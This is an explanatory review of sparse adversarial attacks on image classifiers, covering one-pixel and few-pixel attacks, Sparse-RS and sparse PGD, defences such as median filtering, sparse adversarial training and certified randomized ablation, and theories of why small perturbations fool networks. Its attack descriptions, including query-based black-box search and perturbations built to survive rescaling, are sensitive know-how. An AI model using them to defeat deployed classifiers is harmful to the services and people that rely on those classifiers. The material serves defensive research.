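Nearly all the networks in these studies are convolutional. A vision transformer, a newer kind of network, instead cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and then relates the tokens to one another. Morshed and colleagues suggest that this might dilute the effect of a single pixel, but none of the 32 studies tested this. Their search may have missed one that did, because they could not obtain 25 of the 73 articles that looked relevant.

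Patch size gives some support to the idea. In a common design the patches are 16 by 16 pixels, so one pixel is 1/256 of the input to a token, compared with 1/9 of the input to a 3 by 3 filter. But a token is a weighted sum of the values in its patch, and if training gives some positions large weights, a bright pixel there could still change the token considerably. A direct test would be to run the same one-pixel search on a transformer and a convolutional network trained on the same images, with similar accuracy on unaltered images.

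## Attacks on a handful of pixels, and defences against them

A one-pixel attack leaves most of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly classified, but changing a few more pixels is enough to cause errors on nearly all of them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) reports that current attacks leave a standard CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of about 21% when they can change three pixels, about 6% with five, and 0.1% with ten, which is still less than 1% of the picture. The study also introduced one of these attacks, Gradient-guided Random Search.

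### Why the search is hard

An attacker who can change $k$ pixels must choose which ones to change and what colours to give them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 9 trillion possible sets of five and about $5 \times 10^{41}$ sets of twenty.

A pixel budget is hard to search mainly because of the shape of the set of permitted pictures, not its size. Even with every possible colour, a budget of 20 pixels permits only about $10^{186}$ pictures, far fewer than an L-infinity limit of 8/255 does, and projected gradient descent searches that larger set well. Under an L-infinity limit, every picture on the straight line between two permitted pictures is also permitted, so the set is convex and a search can cross it in small steps. The set permitted by a pixel budget is not convex. If one picture changes only pixel A and another changes only pixel B, the picture halfway between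 them changes both, which a one-pixel budget forbids. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the permitted set as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of $k$ pixels. An ordinary gradient step changes every pixel a little and so leaves this set. The program must then reset all but $k$ pixels, which can undo most of the progress.

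As in the one-pixel attack, the gradient is also a poor guide to what a full pixel change will do. Let $m$ be the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so that the attack succeeds when $m$ falls below zero. If $g$ holds the slopes of $m$ for one pixel's three colour values and $v$ is the change to them, the gradient predicts that $m$ will change by $g \cdot v$. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error of this prediction:

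$$\big|\Delta m - g \cdot v\big| \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|v\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{3\lambda}{2}$$

Here $\lambda$ limits how fast the slopes can change as the pixel's colour changes. The prediction grows in proportion to the length of $v$, but the possible error grows with its square. An attacker who moves the colours a hundredth as far makes the prediction 100 times smaller and the bound on its error 10,000 times smaller. Relative to the prediction, the bound is therefore much smaller for a faint attack than for a pixel that goes from black to white. Partway through attacks on the standard CIFAR-10 network, the correlation between the predicted and the actual effect of changing one more pixel was −0.09, so the size of the prediction was useless as a guide to the actual effect. On nine networks with adversarial training, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28.

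An attack that relies on such predictions to choose its pixels can do very badly. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ranks the pixels by their gradients on the unaltered picture, then tries all eight extreme colours at each pixel in turn. When the November 2026 study limited this method to the five top-ranked pixels, the standard network kept 61.1% robust accuracy, about ten times the figure under the best attacks. The comparison is a little unfair, since Wang and colleagues did not design the method for a fixed pixel budget.

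### Gradient steps and random swaps

Current attacks deal with these problems in one of two ways. Sparse projected gradient descent, developed further in *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024), keeps the gradient but separates the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. It writes the perturbation as a product, $\delta = v \odot b$, where $v$ holds a colour change for every pixel and $b$ is a mask with a 1 for each pixel in use and a 0 for the rest. Gradients cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so the attack gives every pixel a continuous score, adjusts the scores by gradient steps, and switches on the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. It adjusts the colours by the usual signed steps. Small changes in the scores often leave the top $k$ the same, so if the mask stays unchanged for three steps and the attack has not succeeded, it draws new scores at random.

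Sparse-RS, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, is a black-box attack that works in four steps:

1. It picks $k$ pixels at random and gives each one of the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either zero or at their maximum.
2. It swaps some of these pixels for others picked at random, again with random extreme colours.
3. It queries the network and keeps the swap only if the margin has fallen.
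4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with fewer and fewer pixels per swap, until the label changes or the queries run out.

The random attack that Su and colleagues tried makes each guess independently, while Sparse-RS keeps the changes that helped. A calculation in the November 2026 study illustrates the difference. It assumes that 50 of the 1,024 pixels are helpful, and that an attack can change 20 pixels and needs ten of the helpful ones to succeed. An attack that picks its pixels without feedback succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries. One that swaps a single random pixel at a time and keeps only the improvements needs about 300 steps on average.

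Sparse-RS works on large pictures too. Croce and colleagues let it change 50 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet photograph and make up to 10,000 queries. It reduced a VGG network's accuracy to 1.8% and a ResNet-50's to 4.2%, compared with 13.0% and 18.8% for the strongest gradient attack they tested with the same budget. With 150 pixels it fooled the VGG network on every image, and half of the attacks needed no more than 25 queries.

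Neither sparse projected gradient descent nor Sparse-RS is reliably better. On networks trained against sparse attacks, gradients are misleading. One such network kept about 75% robust accuracy at $k = 20$ under sparse projected gradient descent but 35.2% under Sparse-RS. On an ImageNet transformer at $k = 50$, the gradient attack was stronger, leaving 30.5% robust accuracy compared with 40.3% under Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu therefore combined them in sparse-AutoAttack, a version of AutoAttack for pixel budgets. It runs Sparse-RS once and the gradient attack twice. In one gradient run, the attack adjusts only the colours of pixels that the mask has switched on. In the other, it adjusts the colours of all pixels, so that a pixel already has a useful colour when the mask switches it on.

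### Gradient-guided Random Search

The November 2026 attack combines the two approaches in one search. Like Sparse-RS, it swaps pixels and keeps only the swaps that lower the loss, but it uses the gradient to decide which swaps to try. It tends to restore the changed pixels that seem to contribute least and to replace them with pixels that seem promising. It follows the gradient less closely when choosing replacements, because predictions about new pixels are less reliable. It sets each new pixel to an extreme colour determined by the signs of the gradient. Once it has tried a pixel, it does not try it again until a swap succeeds or it runs out of other pixels.

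The rule of keeping only improvements matters most. When the search kept every swap instead, robust accuracy was 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points higher, depending on the network. On the standard CIFAR-10 network at $k = 5$, it rose from 6.0% to 17.5%, which would have made the network look almost three times as robust.

| Network | Pixel budget $k$ | Gradient-guided Random Search | Sparse-AutoAttack |
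|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 3 | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| | 5 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks (five networks) | 20 | 3.1–8.5% | 5.2–8.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks (four networks) | 20 | 6.4–11.8% | 4.7–13.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks (sAT) | 20 | 34.8% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks (sTRADES) | 20 | 58.0% | 61.3% |
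| ImageNet ResNet-50, standard training | 20 | 17.2% | 17.6% |
| | 50 | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| | 100 | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The figures are robust accuracies on 1,000 or 2,000 test images per network, so differences of a point or so between networks mean little. The new attack's result for three pixels comes from a variant that performs equally well on CIFAR-10. In 17 of the study's 18 main comparisons, the single search came within one point of sparse-AutoAttack or beat it, with less than half the maximum computation. Each attack breaks some images that the other misses. Together they reduce robust accuracy to 5.0% for the standard CIFAR-10 network at $k = 5$ and 15.0% for the ImageNet network at $k = 20$, so even the lowest single-attack figures in the table are somewhat too high.

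### Robustness under one limit and weakness under another

CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks resist changes of up to 8/255 fairly well, but they keep only 3% to 9% robust accuracy when an attacker may change 20 pixels. Their training does little to prepare them for such changes because it never moves a pixel value by more than 8/255, and so never includes a pixel changed from black to white.

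Some of the protection carries over. Under a five-pixel attack, one of these networks kept about 45% robust accuracy and a network trained against L2 attacks kept about 60%, compared with 6% for the standard network. Under a ten-pixel attack, the figures were 22.5%, 32.1% and 0.1% respectively. Training against faint changes to the whole picture means an attacker has to change more pixels, but the benefit is nearly gone at 20 pixels.

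There is less sign of a benefit on ImageNet. At $k = 20$, three convolutional networks trained against L-infinity attacks kept 10.5% to 20.3%, about the same as the standard ResNet-50's 17.2%. XCiT, a transformer also trained against these attacks, kept 44.6%. This fits the suggestion that transformers dilute the effect of single pixels, but the evidence is weak because the networks also differ in training and in accuracy on clean images.

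Attacks that change similar numbers of pixels can have very different success rates. Zhong and Liu trained a network against scattered pixel changes on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. It kept 61.2% robust accuracy when the attacker could change any 200 pixels, but only 14.6% when the attacker could change one 14-by-14 patch (196 pixels). The patch attacker has far fewer options because the pixels must be adjacent, but the network had never trained on solid patches.

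Of the methods that do not train on sparse attacks directly, training against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes, gave the best protection, with 16.9% on CIFAR-10 at $k = 20$. An L1 limit permits a few large changes, so Zhong and Liu expect these networks to have met something like a sparse attack in training. But the limit also permits many small changes. In *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to any one value at 32/255 or less, and in the median case L1 attacks kept 97% of their success. Resistance to L1 attacks is thus largely resistance to spread-out changes, which may be why it helps only partly against sparse attacks.

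### Median filtering

A simple defence is to remove pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours before the network receives the picture. A 3 by 3 median filter replaces each pixel's value with the middle value of the nine in the block centred on it. If an attacker sets a pixel to 255 and its eight neighbours lie between 100 and 110, the filter replaces the 255 with a value between 100 and 110.

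The filter works well against attackers who do not expect it. *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) reports tests in which it restored the original prediction on 98% of images altered by a pixel attack, but on only 9% of those altered by DeepFool, which spreads a faint change over the whole image. *Adversarial Scratches* (2022) describes an attack that draws thin coloured curves on ImageNet photographs, changing at most 133 pixels. The filter recovered 77.1% of the images on which this attack had succeeded.

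An attacker who knows about the filter can treat it as another layer of the network. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that such attacks succeeded on every MNIST digit despite a 3 by 3 filter, with perturbations no larger than those needed without the filter. These attacks made faint changes to the whole picture, so they do not show how well the filter would withstand an adaptive attack on a few pixels.

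The filter would probably make such an attack harder without stopping it. One changed pixel can move the median of nine values by only one rank, to the next value above or below, so a lone bright pixel in a smooth area has almost no effect. But an attacker who can change five or more pixels can place five of them among the same nine and set the median to any value. Sparse-RS would need no information about the filter, because it measures only how the output of the whole system responds to each swap.

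### Training against sparse attacks

Adversarial training also works against attacks with a pixel budget, if the attack used in training is strong. Zhong and Liu tested networks trained with other researchers' method to resist an older sparse attack called PGD₀. One had 61.1% robust accuracy at $k = 20$ under PGD₀, but 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack.

Zhong and Liu trained instead against 20 steps of sparse projected gradient descent, with a budget of 120 pixels in training to prepare the network for $k = 20$ pixels in testing. One version, sAT, trains only on attacked images, while the other, sTRADES, trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's output changes under attack. At the test budget, a normally trained network had 93.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. sAT reached 84.5% clean and 36.2% robust accuracy, and sTRADES reached 89.8% and 61.7%, although the newer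 attack has since lowered the robust accuracy of sTRADES to 58.0%.

The effect of sAT on clean accuracy varies by dataset. On German traffic signs, sAT lowered clean accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.8%, while robust accuracy against changes to 600 of 50,176 pixels rose from 0.3% to 85.4%. On ImageNet-100, clean accuracy rose from 83.0% to 86.2%, though a difference of three points on 500 test images could be chance.

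This kind of training is slow. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried to replace the 20 attack steps with one. Doing this naively with sAT left no robust accuracy, because a single step finds the wrong pixels and the network learns to handle only those. Training against a pixel budget is also unusually unstable. A slight change in the weights can make a quite different set of pixels the most harmful, so the direction in which training should move the weights can change abruptly.

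Their remedy smooths the loss by replacing the all-or-nothing labels with softer probabilities taken from the network's own predictions, and by including clean images as well as attacked ones. With this loss and some added noise, one-step training reached 63.0% robust accuracy and 82.5% clean accuracy in 50 minutes. Their best 20-step version reached 65.5% and 82.2% in more than five hours. Both networks are more robust than the original sTRADES network but more than seven points less accurate on clean images.

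### A guarantee from random subsets

All of these robust accuracies are upper bounds that a better attack could lower. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) proposed a classifier whose answers come with a proof of robustness. It hides all but a few randomly chosen pixels, classifies what remains with a network, repeats this for many random choices, and returns the most frequent class. The network is trained on images masked in the same way, with a special code that distinguishes hidden pixels from black ones.

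The proof rests on the fact that a changed pixel can affect a vote only if the random choice includes it. If the picture has $d$ pixels, each vote uses $r$ of them, and the attacker changes $k$, then the share of possible votes that include at least one changed pixel is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-k}{r} \Big/ \binom{d}{r}$$

For a CIFAR-10 picture with $r = 75$, one changed pixel appears in 75/1,024 of the subsets, or 7.3%, and at least one of five changed pixels appears in about 32%. In the worst case, the correct class loses all the votes from this share of subsets, $\Delta$. It still has a majority if it began with more than $0.5 + \Delta$ of the votes, which is 57.3% for one pixel and about 82% for five. The prediction is also safe if the leading class is ahead of every other class by more than $2\Delta$, because the attack can take at most $\Delta$ from the leader and give at most $\Delta$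 to a rival. For five pixels the lead must exceed about 63 points, so a vote of 80% to 10% is safe even though 80% falls just short of the first condition.

The guarantee covers every choice of pixels and colours, including those made by an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. But with $r = 75$, at least one of any ten changed pixels appears in 53% of the subsets, so even a unanimous vote certifies at most nine changed pixels.

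There are too many possible subsets to count every vote, so Levine and Feizi estimated the votes by sampling. For each picture they used 1,000 random subsets to find the leading class and another 10,000 to estimate its share, which gives a guarantee with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, the classifier with $r = 75$ had 78.25% clean accuracy, and for at least half of all test images its answer was correct and certified against any change to seven pixels. A standard network's robust accuracy is below 1% when eight pixels can be changed. Without the defence, however, the same kind of network had 93.02% clean accuracy and needed only one run per picture instead of 11,000. Keeping more pixels raises clean accuracy but weakens the guarantee. With $r = 150$, clean accuracy was 85.22% and the median certificate fell to four pixels.

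On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels gave 61.00% clean accuracy and a median certificate of 16 pixels, compared with 76.15% accuracy and no guarantee for an ordinary ResNet-50. The certificates are also conservative. On MNIST the median certificate was eight pixels, but the attack that Levine and Feizi tried had to change 31 pixels before the median digit was misclassified.

Later methods avoid the random sampling. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), as described in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024), split the pixels into fixed, non-overlapping groups and take one vote from each. A changed pixel can then affect only one vote, so a class that leads by more than $2k$ votes still wins after any change to $k$ pixels. With 64 groups and a vote of 50 to 14, for example, no change to 17 pixels could alter the result. The 2024 paper's own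 classifier, Box-NN, gave better certificates than the earlier methods for most pixel budgets.

One can also check an existing small network exactly, without changing how it classifies. This requires a limit on how far $k$ changed pixels can push a score inside the network. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that when the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the exact limit is the largest push each pixel could give, summed over the top $k$ pixels. If the largest pushes are 5, 3 and 1 and $k$ is 3, the limit is 9, whereas a looser method that multiplies the largest push by three gives 15. Using the tighter limit made the best exact checker 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests, which used small networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

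### What an attacker needs in practice

Like the one-pixel attack, these attacks require the attacker either to edit the digital picture after any resizing or to make a change that survives the earlier processing. Sparse-RS also needs the network's output scores for up to thousands of versions of one picture, and the operator of an online service could notice or limit so many queries. An attacker who has neither the scores nor the network's weights can prepare the perturbation on another network and hope that it also works on the target. When Zhong and Liu transferred 20-pixel attacks between two CIFAR-10 networks of different design, 40% to 57% succeeded.

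Resizing a photograph can greatly weaken an attack that changes only a few pixels. If software halves the width and height by averaging, each new pixel is the mean of four old ones, so changing one old pixel from black to white has only a quarter of the effect on the new pixel. If it reduces the photograph from 2,240 to 224 pixels on each side, the effect falls to a hundredth. The attacker would then have to recolour a block of 100 pixels in the original to control one pixel in the network's input.

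Compression does less damage, at least to thin lines. *Adversarial Scratches* reports that JPEG compression altered the scratches only marginally, yet restored the correct label often enough to count as an effective defence. Many of the attacked pictures were probably so close to a decision boundary that a slight change moved them back across it.

Attackers can plan for such processing. In 2017 OpenAI showed a photograph of a cat with a faint perturbation that made a network label it a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". OpenAI then searched for a perturbation that worked on average over many random rescalings, and the result fooled the network at every scale in the intended range. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the search produced a picture that withstood those as well. These perturbations could alter every pixel, so an attacker limited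 to a handful would have much less room to make the same adjustment.

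## Why small changes alter the answer

Researchers do not agree on why a change that people ignore can alter a network's answer. The main proposed causes are the way networks add up many small effects, faint patterns in the training images, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, the size of the region a network assigns to each class, and the way networks store many features in few units. These explanations overlap, and several causes may be at work at once.

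### Many small effects that add up

The explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues starts from the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each value in the picture by a weight and adds up the products. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this score by the sum of all the $w_i\delta_i$. If no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the score rises most when every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

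$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \delta_i \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

Here $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so at the usual limit of 8/255 the shift is about $96m$, although each value contributes only about $0.03m$. Suppose $m$ is 0.05 and the score is the logarithm of the odds in favour of "cat". The shift is then 4.8, enough to reduce 99% confidence to 50%. Random noise of the same strength does far less because its effects mostly cancel. If the weights are of similar size, its typical effect is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, about 55 times smaller. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that noise had a weak effect on handwritten digits.

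The best evidence for this account is that linear classifiers have the same weakness. The error rate of one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% after a perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ that left the digits legible. Adversarial examples therefore do not require a deep network or a convoluted decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a radial basis function network, which is confident only near patterns it has stored. Its error rate rose to 55.4%, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a deep network built from nearly linear units.

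The account could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar images learn similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one set of weights lines up with the others. When a digit altered to fool a deep network also fooled a linear classifier, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

However, the derivation is incomplete because the score of the unaltered picture is also a sum of 3,072 terms, so the correct class's lead could grow with the number of values as fast as the attack's effect does. Many values make a classifier fragile only if their contributions to the lead largely cancel or most of the lead comes from a few of them.

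The strongest objection to the linear account is that networks are not linear over the distances involved. Most networks are exactly linear within small regions of image space, but their slopes change at the boundaries between regions. On a strict reading of the linear account, a picture and its attacked version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different ones, and that a line in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. This refutes the strict reading but weakens the looser claim that the effects roughly add up less, because a function can cross many regions whose slopes are nearly the same. Still, the slopes must change enough to matter, because attacks that take many small steps work better than attacks that take one large step, as Salvatore and colleagues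 point out.

Su and colleagues' finding that changing one pixel can be enough looks like a counterexample to linear accumulation, because one pixel has only three values to add up. A one-pixel change can be as long as a faint change to the whole picture, but this only partly answers the objection. With weights of equal size, the formula gives a shift of at most $3m$ for one pixel, compared with $96m$ for a whole-picture change of the same length. A single pixel could defeat a linear classifier only if the picture was already close to the boundary or the weights at that pixel were far above average. The slopes also change over such a long move, so the gradient predicts the effect of a full pixel change badly. Linear accumulation therefore explains faint changes to a whole picture well but explains the effect of a single bright pixel poorly.

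### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the images. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, and a pattern can predict the label well even if a faint change to the image reverses the pattern.

Suppose that pixel values average 0.01 above mid-grey in cat pictures and 0.01 below it in dog pictures, and that each value also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Nobody could see the difference, but averaging a picture's 3,072 values reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.0045, so the average brightness is enough to identify the animal 98.7% of the time. An attacker who darkens every value in the cat pictures by 0.02, or about 5/255, gives them the average brightness of dog pictures, and accuracy on them falls to 1.3%.

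Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it meets the first condition below and robustly useful if it also meets the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

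The first condition is that the feature agrees with the label on average, and the second is that it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation. A non-robust feature, such as average brightness in the example, meets only the first.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
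2. For each training picture they chose a new class and searched for a perturbation that made the network return it. They limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 0.5, less than a third of the length of a one-pixel change from black to white.
3. They gave the altered picture the new class as its label, so that what a person would still call a cat might now have the label "ship".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, then tested it on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

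They also repeated the procedure on a selection of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine classes.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, nine ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, with each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the ImageNet classes. The labels in the second row look random to a person, yet the network learned enough from the perturbations to classify most ordinary photographs correctly. The third row is stronger evidence because every cat was labelled "deer", every deer was labelled "dog", and so on. A network that relied on what people see would have labelled the test cats "deer" and been wrong nearly every time. The perturbations must have contained enough information about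 the new classes to outweigh what people see in many of the pictures.

In another experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features from the training pictures. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activity as the training picture in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The altered pictures should mainly contain features that the robust network uses. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way, without attacks, had 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at a Euclidean limit of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% after ordinary training on the original pictures. Changing the pictures therefore produces a good deal of robustness without any change to the training method, though much less than adversarial training, which gave 82.5% robust accuracy.

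In one of several published replies to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh suggested that the attack may also shift visible features slightly towards the new label, and found that a network can get a little accuracy from this leak. The leak cannot easily explain the third row of the table, where the visible features favour the wrong class. In a more serious reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary pictures. At least some adversarial examples therefore involve no useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are one sufficient cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the examples without useful features "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots that come from one network's particular weights.

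The relabelling experiment also does not show how useful the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a harder test of whether a network can learn good general-purpose representations from these features alone, as it should if they are as useful as ordinary ones. The fall in accuracy from 95.3% to 63.3% already suggests that they are less useful, at least in the form in which an attack adds them to a picture.

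If two networks rely on the same fragile features, a perturbation that reverses those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled pictures, and the kinds that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks designed for another network. This supports their account, but the linear account also predicts that similar networks have similar weaknesses.

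### Distances in high-dimensional space

Other arguments attribute fragility to the number of dimensions of the input, regardless of what the network has learned. The band within six degrees of the equator covers about a tenth of a globe's surface, but on a sphere in 3,072 dimensions a band of the same width covers more than 99.9999% of it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. However a classifier divides such a sphere in half, nearly every point in one half is close to the other half.

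Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a bound on any classifier. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, take a class $c$ to which the classifier assigns no more than half the surface. The share of the class's points that the classifier either gets wrong or labels differently within a distance $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$1 - V_c \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

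$V_c$ is the peak density of the class divided by the density of an even spread over the whole sphere. If two classes each fill half the sphere evenly, $V_c$ is 2. In that case, with 3,072 dimensions and a distance of 0.1, fewer than one point in three million is safe. In three dimensions, the same formula gives no guarantee.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on a problem in which the correct answer is always known. Their classes were two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But when they used projected gradient descent to search only the inner sphere, where the correct answer could not change, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. For comparison, the closest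 two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that if a classifier is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and one in ten million gives about 0.23, so making errors 100,000 times rarer little more than doubles the distance. The networks they trained came close to this limit, so for this problem the remaining errors, however rare, are enough to explain the adversarial examples. The errors were avoidable, since a simpler network whose form suited the problem learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data, and had no adversarial examples.

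Photographs do not lie evenly on a sphere. For pictures whose values lie between 0 and 1, Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar bound, in which $\varepsilon$ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation and $U_c$ is the peak density of the class:

$$1 - U_c\, \frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Adversarial examples are unavoidable in this sense if the classifier labels every possible picture, assigns at most half of them to the class, and the pictures of the class are spread out enough given the attacker's limit. For a class spread evenly over all possible pictures, $U_c$ is 1, and perturbations of length 1 leave at most 0.03% of its pictures safe.

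For real images the last condition probably fails. If the pictures of a class were spread evenly over only half the range of each value, they would occupy $2^{-3072}$ of the space, $U_c$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the bound would guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 18. By comparison, changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. Photographs are much more concentrated than in this example, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Under the theorem, any change of label within $\varepsilon$ also counts as a success, even if the correct answer changes too. Two pictures of pure noise are on average only about 23 apart, so a perturbation of length 18 could change what a picture shows.

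Shafahi and colleagues separated the effect of the number of dimensions from that of the spread of the data by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This adds dimensions but no information, and they proved that it does not make the problem harder in any important way. Doubling the width and height doubles the length of the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier, so the perturbation stays the same relative to the size of the picture. An ordinary network trained on the enlarged digits was still far easier to fool, so that extra weakness came from training. CIFAR-10 pictures have almost the same number of values as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but networks were much less robust on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. The researchers conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of dimensions.

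Later work has extended these arguments but has not shown that they hold for trained networks and real photographs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks with random weights. Ilyas and colleagues object that people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections, which would be impossible if the limit were truly unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that concentration alone is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples.

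### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimensions, but those of the region that a network assigns to each class. In March 2026 they defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all pictures that it assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%:

$$PM = \{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

To sample this set, they started from a picture of random noise and followed the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passed 90%. They repeated this from many starting points and measured in how many directions the resulting pictures varied. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ along the principal directions of the sample:

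$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Three equal variances give a value of 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.4, so directions with little variation hardly count.

A standard CIFAR-10 network had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second method, which compares each picture's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The gap was even wider on ImageNet, where the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. Nearly all the pictures that the CIFAR-10 network confidently classified as cats looked like noise to a person.

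Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region extending in so many directions must come close to every picture, including pictures of other classes. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of the $D$ dimensions and has its centre at a random point. The expected squared distance from another random point is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2$$

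where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term arises because two random values between 0 and 1 have an expected squared difference of 1/6, and in $D-d$ directions the ellipsoid has no width with which to reduce it. The second term is the distance left in the other $d$ directions after subtracting the size of the ellipsoid.

With $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues give about 50 for one that extends in all 3,072 dimensions, with radii between 6 and 30. The formula gives only about 11 in that case, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. Even a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, four times the length of an 8/255 perturbation, so the model illustrates the trend but does not explain why attacks as small as 8/255 succeed.

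They predicted that more robust networks would have regions with fewer dimensions, and that those regions would be farther from a random picture. Both predictions held in tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to about 71%. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio fell to about 250, still far above that of photographs. The squared distance from random noise rose from near zero for the regions with the most dimensions to about 600 for those with the fewest. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for horses, dogs and deer had participation ratios of 80 to 140, and some of the pictures sampled from them were recognisable. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and every sample shown looked like noise.

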